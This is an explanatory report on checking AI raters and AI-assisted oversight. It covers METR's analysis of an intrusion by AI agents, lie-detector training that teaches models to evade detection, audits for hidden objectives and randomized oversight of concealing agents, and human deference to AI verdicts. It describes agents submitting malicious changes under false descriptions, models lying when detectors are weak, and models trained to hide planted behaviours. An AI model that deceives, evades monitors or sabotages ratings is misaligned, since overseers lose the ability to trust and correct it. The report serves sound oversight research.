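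Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another made up differences between two datasets. METR was also concerned that the agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and the write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When asked to review the case, a second analysis agent said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

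About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific sign that its analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

The records also had gaps. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 logs that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 logs from a broader search. No analysis of the first set could have described the agents missing from it. *How good are slop-vestigators* scores AI investigators on how well they recover the findings of a finished human report. A commenter objects that much of METR's difficulty was in noticing what was missing and asking for it, which a test with a fixed set of logs does not measure.

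METR checked the agents' work against firm evidence where it could. The logs did not record when each action happened, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a log. This suggested that the agents in their logs were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, though the logs recorded only a little over 90% of it because many were missing parts. These checks took little effort and gave a number, unlike reading a sample of the analysis and judging whether it seemed right.

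METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but no one could have read the logs in the time available. Its account shows what kinds of error to expect from AI analysts, but not how common they are, because nobody had gold labels for the investigation as a whole.

### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. It is fast and consistent, but it can't detect a fault that none of its inputs triggers. If a program fails on 1% of possible inputs, it has about a 60% chance of passing 50 randomly chosen tests.

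A program can also pass every test and still be unacceptable. METR found that AI agents often write code that works but has formatting errors, poor test coverage or low overall quality, according to PulseAugur's *METR research finds AI agents struggle with code quality beyond automated tests*. These problems make the code hard to use as it stands, so a developer who counts only passed tests will overestimate how much useful work the agents do.

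Mutation testing is a standard way to check a test suite. A computer makes small changes that break a correct program, then counts how many of the broken versions fail the suite's tests. This is an automated planted-error test, so it is easy to repeat. But it only measures how well the suite detects broken behaviour, so a person still has to judge whether another programmer could maintain the code.

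### AI raters that judge their own work

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work in November 2026, and Hong reported that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer uses the same model to write and rate reports, a bad report may get a good score just because it resembles what the rater would have written.

Measuring an AI rater's preference for its own work requires gold labels, since that work may be better. The developer can collect pairs of reports in which experts have established which is worse. Suppose the rater prefers the worse report in 20% of pairs when it wrote neither, and in 45% when it wrote the worse one. The 25-point difference is a reasonable estimate of self-preference, provided the gaps in quality are similar in both groups. Removing names from the reports may not reduce the preference, because style can reveal which model wrote a report.

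Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model will be lenient towards other models from the same company.

### Lie detectors in labelling

Some tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. One such tool is a lie detector, a small classifier that learns which patterns of activity accompany deceptive answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether using a lie detector to label training data makes a model honest or better at avoiding detection, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

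The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks an app's AI assistant about recent problems, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the assistant's notes. The researchers trained the lie detector on 5% of the data, using labels that stood in for expensive expert checks. They then simulated cheaper raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector exposes it. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

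If the detector catches a share t of lies, and which ones it catches is a matter of luck, the average value of a lie is

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

By this calculation, lying earns a higher average reward than honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But a model that learned by trying out its own answers lied 93% of the time when trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies. The detector probably missed some kinds of lie more often than others, so the model could find those kinds and earn the full 2 points for them.

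With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the same training method produced a model that lied only 8% of the time. The lying rate changed abruptly, and models lied in the great majority of their answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70–75% of lies. Direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answers, was much safer and kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic catch rates. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also reduced lying.

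The detector's setting therefore matters a great deal. When Cundy and Gleave let it wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful answers, it caught about 68% of lies. At 1%, it caught about 91%, so nine more false alarms per 1,000 truthful answers were enough to move it out of the dangerous range. A developer who chose the 0.1% setting to save raters' time could end up with a dishonest model.

These exact thresholds probably won't hold elsewhere, because the experiment used one dataset, simulated raters and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer undetected lies, though detectors also tend to work better on larger models. Facts still need to be checked separately, because a lie detector would not catch the false causal claim in the 40-claim report if the system sincerely treated it as true.

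### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A program checks that every step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, so a rater doesn't need to read the proof to know whether it is valid, however long it is and whether a person or an AI system wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. It should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Definitions can mislead too. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different.

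The same problem arises when a proof is about a model of real software. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review the Miden VM, which runs programs in a way that others can verify. AI agents built a Lean model of the part that executes programs, which led to 95 machine-checked proofs covering much of the system's core library. These proofs apply to the real system only if the model behaves the same way. One way to look for differences is to run the same programs on both and compare the results.

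A statement may take ten lines when its proof takes thousands, so checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. The reviewer also has to check any unfamiliar definitions the statement relies on. An expert who hasn't seen the original claim can help by translating the formal version back into ordinary language. The reviewer can also try the statement on simple cases with known answers. A developer can test the reviewers by planting statements that are subtly wrong.

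### A test procedure

The test should begin with planted errors that the tool's builders have never seen. Builders who know the errors will improve the tool on those first, and the measured catch rate will then overstate how well it catches other errors. Anthropic has used a similar method to test people and tools that look for hidden problems in models. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a game in which auditors investigated a model that the company had trained to exploit errors in reward models. An auditor who knows the answer can't be tested on the same model again, so a developer needs a supply of new cases.

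Anthropic later built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. It confirmed that every model showed its behaviour. It also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked, because otherwise a weak tool could have scored well just by prompting them to confess. Before that training, the models confessed on about 9% or 51% of test prompts, depending on how Anthropic had planted the behaviour. Afterwards they confessed on only 1–2%.

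To measure false alarms, the developer also needs outputs that someone has confirmed are sound. METR's collection includes 8,229 logs that METR presumed harmless without a full review, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect auditor would flag the mislabeled logs and appear to have a 6% false alarm rate, so METR reported its results only on the logs that people had reviewed. Measuring a 10% false alarm rate to within one percentage point requires about 3,460 sound items, or about 860 to within two points.

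A second tool can then recheck the critic's flags. Suppose it catches 80% of flawed reports, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the critic's. Of the 117 flags, about 20 would remain, 15 of them correct, but four of the flawed reports the critic caught would now get through. If the second tool is a copy of the critic, it will probably repeat most of the 98 false alarms. METR's second analysis agent shows how little another opinion from the same model can add. By contrast, Shenoy and colleagues found that human and AI auditors identified different problems in the same research.

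People should also audit a random sample of the outputs that the tools accept. The audit is unlikely to find rare flaws. If one of 883 accepted reports is flawed, a sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including it. But if exploitation had raised the share of flawed reports to 20%, experts who recognise 80% of flawed reports would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one in that sample. Checking 20 full reports takes about 67 hours.

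Random audits might also discourage misconduct by systems that can anticipate them. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply the economic principle that a penalty deters misconduct when its expected size exceeds the gain. If cutting a corner gains 0.4 points, and auditors check one report in 50 and recognise 80% of violations, the penalty has to exceed 25 points. Developers can set penalties this large because they write the training objective. Gans and Holden show that rare audits are enough only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the system can't learn which outputs auditors will check. Developers should therefore keep the logs where the system can't change them. The theory also assumes that the system knows it is misbehaving, so this deterrent doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

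At least one check should stay out of training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend for lie detectors. Leaving its score out of the reward is not enough, because a developer who trains 20 versions of a system and releases the one that does best on the check is still selecting for whatever the check misses. After using a check this way several times, the developer needs a new one.

The developer should repeat the tests after each round of training and whenever someone changes the tool. Each test needs about 73 flawed outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 80%. Most of those outputs will need to contain planted errors, so the audit of accepted reports has to reveal any new kinds of flaw that training has introduced. If the tool's approval rate rises while the audit finds more flawed reports, the developer should stop training on the tool's verdicts and return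 to a version of the system from before this began.

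## Dividing the judging between people and AI

When an AI rater and a pool of people judge the same reports, the AI rater is often more accurate overall, but the people may still be right about some of the reports it gets wrong. To benefit from this, a developer needs people who judge independently of the AI, and a way to tell when to prefer their verdicts to the AI's.

### What a person can add

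Routing means deciding, item by item, whether to use the person's verdict or the AI rater's. Shi and colleagues define two quantities that limit what it can achieve. The opportunity is the share of items where the person is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share where the person is wrong and the AI is right. A perfect router would pick the right verdict whenever either of them gave one, so

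accuracy of perfect routing = AI accuracy + opportunity

A real router gains one correct verdict each time it replaces an AI error with a correct human verdict, and loses one each time it replaces a correct AI verdict with a human error.

The potential gain from dividing the judging depends on how often people are right when the AI is wrong, which average accuracy can hide. Suppose an AI rater judges 800 of 1,000 research reports correctly. The table shows the same reports judged by a person working alone, a person who sees the AI's reasoning, and a person who copies every AI verdict.

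| | Alone | With help | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of the 800 the AI gets right | 600 | 680 | 800 |
| Correct, of the 200 the AI gets wrong | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Person's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of perfect routing | 90% | 82% | 80% |

With the AI's help, the person's average accuracy stays at 70%, but they correct four-fifths fewer of the AI's mistakes. The person who copies the AI has the highest accuracy but corrects none of its mistakes.

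Jain and colleagues therefore measure reliance separately on the two groups of items. On items the AI gets wrong, over-reliance is how much less accurate people are with help than alone, which in the example is a drop from 50% to 10%. On items the AI gets right, under-reliance is how often people with help are still wrong, which is 15% here. Measuring over-reliance requires gold labels and a comparison group that works without help.

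### A task where routing worked

Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers. They took the majority answer among the rest as the AI's verdict, and the share of those answers that matched it as the AI's confidence. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted people.

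Using the human verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The size of the gain follows from a simple formula:

gain = share of items routed to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. The people were seven points less accurate than the AI across the whole set, but they only had to be more accurate on the sentences they received.

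The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. But routing beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds, so the improvement doesn't depend on that exact threshold.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

The same researchers then tested whether AI help would make people more accurate on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They gave nine groups different parts of the fact-checker's output and had a tenth group work without AI help. The groups averaged 72 people. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

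| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right, did no measurable harm when it was wrong, and was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

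This is probably because a search can turn up useful pages even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. For the false causal claim in the 40-claim report, the fact-checker might quote the study's methods section and still mark the claim as accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation might notice that the study assigned no treatments, but one who also sees the verdict and an argument for it may accept the verdict without checking further.

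One group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people working alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the text because there was so much of it.

Raters over-relied on the AI even though their screens warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which such warnings made people more alert. Of those who were warned, 93% reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. But people who notice some errors can still fail to correct the one in front of them.

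Bonuses did not prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among people working without AI help, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than people who worked alone.

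### Practice changed the result

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers repeated the evidence-only test with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and sending those sentences to people with evidence-only help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

This is the best result in the study, but the help may not explain all of the two-point improvement over unassisted routing. The repeat was open to all earlier participants, so many of the raters had practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing to unassisted people reached 90.3%. Adding the evidence raised that to 90.5%, a difference too small to mean much.

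By then, the most leading kind of help lowered scores. People who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together scored 70.0% on the low-confidence sentences, compared with 74.1% for people working alone. In the earlier round, the same help had made no significant difference overall. Better raters get more right on their own, so wrong verdicts can overturn more correct judgements.

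A tool that helps new raters may therefore stop helping them after several weeks of work. The simplest precaution is to keep having raters judge a random share of the items without the tool, which shows how they are improving and whether the tool still helps.

### A smaller gain on a wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing works beyond fact-checking. They compared people with GPT-5-mini on eight of their nine datasets, excluding one where the model was almost always right. They set the routing thresholds on 40% of the items and reported results on the other 952. Routing scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

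The difference is about four items. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The result is compatible with a small gain, no change or a small loss.

Perfect routing could have done much better, since people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. But the AI's confidence did not show which items these were. On the three deception datasets, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the items where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of unassisted people scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%, so by the formula above, sending all such items to people would have lowered accuracy.

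The researchers tried to improve people's accuracy on these items by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on items it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller gain could be chance.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. By the stricter measure it isn't, because people did no worse where the AI was wrong than they had alone. But they had given so few correct answers alone that their scores had little room to fall. The more modest conclusion is that two suggestions helped people find right answers the AI already had, but did little to help them correct its errors.

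The suggestions also seem to have made people's answers more alike. Without help, taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. With help, it raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%. (Subtask delegation produced a similarly small gain when combined with routing.)

### Fewer corrections on safety tasks

The largest of these studies, published in October 2026, provides the clearest evidence of how assistance affects people's ability to correct an AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety. Unassisted committees of three people scored 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so sending each item to whichever of the two was right would have scored 78.0%.

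The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and with no indication of its confidence. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares each kind of help with the model that supplied it. The percentages for "AI right" and for perfect routing with help are calculated from the study's other figures.

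| | All items | AI right | AI wrong | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: no help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Compared with Sonnet: candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72% |
| Compared with Gemini: no help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Compared with Gemini: subtasks | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71% |

With subtasks, average accuracy rose by two points, but people made about two-fifths fewer corrections. A developer who judged the tool by average accuracy would adopt it, even though doing so would take about five points off the best result any router could achieve.

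For example, in one item a chatbot had told a user that their demographic was less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters correctly judged the reply deceptive. Sonnet offered one answer that called the reply "not deceptive", on the grounds that it was truthful, and another that correctly called it deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw these answers chose the wrong one.

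This was common. On the dataset that includes this conversation, when Sonnet favoured a wrong answer but also listed the right one, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so something else must have influenced them, perhaps the quality of Sonnet's reasons.

People had little left to decide in the subtasks. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, Gemini filled in several answers, all favouring the same reply, and all three raters agreed with it. The three raters who worked without help had each chosen the other reply, as had the original user.

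The loss matters most when people are the last check on a dangerous action. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, unassisted committees were right 89.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, but rose on safe plans.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited each group through a separate study, and their records don't establish random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a weaker group would normally do worse on all the items, whereas the people with help did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Deference to the AI explains that pattern more naturally than a difference in ability does.

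The loss on factual questions is probably partly due to the models that supplied the help being unable to search the web, while the versions used for comparison could. On questions that need web research, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. A tool that had looked up the facts might have lowered it less.

### Why routing missed the corrections

Shi and colleagues tried several rules for using the 12.7% of items where people could have corrected Sonnet. One picked the more confident verdict. Another sent an item to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict whether each verdict was right. They combined these rules with different measures of confidence in 260 configurations. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of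 the person and the AI.

This comparison is demanding because the better source differs between datasets, and a developer might not know which it is. Routing each item to the more self-consistent of Sonnet and the unassisted committee scored 67.9% across all 3,163 test items, slightly better than the 67.0% from always using Sonnet. Perfect routing would have scored 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the available improvement over Sonnet alone.

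The main obstacle was that models are often confident when they are wrong. The researchers asked each model the same question five times to measure consistency. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so the rule kept it even though the committee was right. People can also agree on a wrong answer. On some logic puzzles, two of three people answered "unknown, unknown, unknown", which outweighed a correct but less consistent AI answer.

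Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy did not solve this. An AI rater that is right on 65% of reports and states 65% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the developer choose which reports to send to a person. Routing requires confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini 68%.

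Some rules hardly relied on people. One of the rules fitted to Gemini's results relied on the AI for every item and so missed all 418 available corrections.

Shi's team also tried routing questions by subject matter. Xu and colleagues had found that people were good at simple web searches and at recognising manipulation, while the AI was better at finding technical sabotage. Shi's team turned these patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether people or the AI should answer it. This method scored 4.6 points higher than the AI alone on one deception dataset but 6.9 points lower on the cultural questions, and on average it did no better.

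### Why the three studies differ

The three studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In each, showing people the AI's answers helped mainly when those answers were right. Giving people evidence without a verdict worked best, but only the fact-checking study tested this, so the later results don't contradict that finding.

Routing worked in that study because the AI's confidence helped predict whether it was right, and people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. The researchers had trained the fact-checker for that one task, and they sampled it 50 times per sentence. The later studies used general models on many kinds of question, including some where the models were confidently wrong and others where people did no better than the models. They also set their thresholds on items separate from the test items, which is a stricter test.

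The tasks also differed in how much a person could help when the AI was unsure. A person with a search engine can still check a single sentence, but when the AI is unsure about an advanced science question, the question is often hard for everyone. In the 40-claim report, a developer could send the misstated figure to any careful rater but would have to send the false causal claim to an expert.

None of the three studies tested this with specialists, and all of them used models that were small, old or much weaker than the strongest available by late 2026. Stronger models make fewer errors, so people have fewer to correct. Whether people can catch the remaining errors has to be tested for each task.

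### When experts see the AI's verdict first

Expertise does not remove the tendency to defer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a task that needed almost no skill. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

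When the proposed grade was too low, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.59 points from the fair grade if they believed the proposal came from an AI, and 1.39 points if they believed it came from a colleague. The study reports the effect of the AI label as 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the proposed grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

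Since the grade and the exercise were identical, the label must have caused the difference. Teachers who rated the AI as more capable tended to change its harsh grade less. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), the teachers who deferred most were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. A developer might well prefer to hire people with these traits to check an AI rater.

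The experts who watched teaching videos also caught more of the AI's over-generous scores than its harsh ones, which matters when testing reviewers with planted errors. If reviewers treat strictness as a sign of competence, a test that plants only over-generous scores will overestimate how well they correct an AI rater that wrongly rejects sound reports.

The teachers saw the proposed grade before giving their own, so we can't tell from this experiment whether grading first would have helped. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance, but they did not test this. Shi and colleagues list it as future work.

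Two studies described earlier had people decide first, and neither suggests that this is enough. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment answered each question before discussing it with a model, but their final answers were still less accurate than the model's. The teaching-video experts scored every video alone first and then missed more than half of the planted errors. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so deciding first may have helped somewhat.

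Recording a person's first verdict is useful even if people change their minds too easily afterwards. The developer can use the saved verdict for routing, so the help can't erase a correction the person has already made. In the example with 1,000 reports, this would keep perfect routing at 90% or better instead of 82%, but recording a first verdict on every item uses up most of the time the tool saves.

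### Whether people should keep judging

The case for using AI raters alone is strongest where questions have correct answers and the AI already finds more of them than people do. Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want people to stay involved, but they accept that there would be little reason to include people in most decisions if AI alone consistently beat people and AI together. They describe this as the default trajectory.

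Human review can make an AI rater's labels worse. Suppose the rater judges 40,000 claims and gets 97% right, leaving 1,200 errors. The developer sends the 4,000 least certain verdicts to people, and these include 600 of the errors. If people correct 30% of those errors but wrongly overturn 10% of the 3,400 correct verdicts, they fix 180 labels and break 340. At five minutes per claim, the developer has paid for 333 hours of work that made the labels less accurate. If people wrongly overturned only 3% of the correct verdicts, they would break 102 labels, and the review would reduce the total number of errors by 78.

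Jain's team replies that people and AI systems have different weaknesses, so a system in training might find it harder to exploit both than just one. The October study supports the claim that their weaknesses differ. Perfect routing between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1% on the test items, compared with 74.9% for perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini. Gemini was about as accurate as the people, but it shared more of Sonnet's errors. A developer who replaces people with a second model could therefore catch fewer of the first model's errors, even if average accuracy stays the same.

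The second half remains untested, because none of the three studies trained a system against the combined verdicts. Earlier evidence shows that people have weaknesses too, such as a preference for confident writing. Combining raters makes exploitation harder only if the router sends people the outputs that fool the AI rater. If a flawed output also makes the AI rater confident, the router will never send it to a person.

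Another reason to keep people as judges is that some judgements are meant to find out what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are right about their own preferences by definition, that human values change, and that an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in entirely new situations without asking them. This argument is persuasive for questions of taste but not of fact.

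It also applies to the people whose preferences are at stake, not to anyone a developer hires. One of the October datasets asked raters which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. On the test items, committees of hired raters matched the user's choice 46.1% of the time, and Sonnet matched it 53.4% of the time. The raters did not see the earlier conversation, which made the task harder for everyone, but a developer who wants to know what users prefer should still ask the users themselves.

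The argument from trust applies regardless of whether people or AI raters are more accurate today. Jain's team warns that more capable AI raters might sabotage the ratings. People can too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. Xu and colleagues add that AI raters may share blind spots with the systems they judge and are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. An AI rater's average accuracy on ordinary items is weak evidence about these risks, because the damage would come from a few chosen cases.

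A developer can accept this argument without having people judge every output, or even every uncertain one. AI raters can produce the training labels while people write the criteria and check the raters on a random sample. As Jain and colleagues point out, human judgements are already used to train and evaluate AI raters. People's lower speed matters less for these checks, because the sample can be small enough for several experts to spend hours on each item.

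Even this role requires people to establish the truth without simply accepting the AI's account of it. Jain's team expects gold labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve. If an AI rater and a panel of experts disagree about a research report and nobody can tell which is right, the developer can no longer measure whether people are adding corrections or mistakes. Shi and colleagues suggest that help should then consist of evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can verify, even when they could not have produced the answer themselves. Their experiments did not involve systems more capable than people in every area, so they can't show how well this would work with such systems.

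The European Union's AI Act includes a requirement for human oversight, but Jain's team argues that such oversight is effective only if the person adds something to the AI. An official who approves every verdict may satisfy the requirement but will correct none of the AI's errors. Measuring how often reviewers overturn planted wrong verdicts, and how often they overturn right ones, would show whether the oversight is effective.
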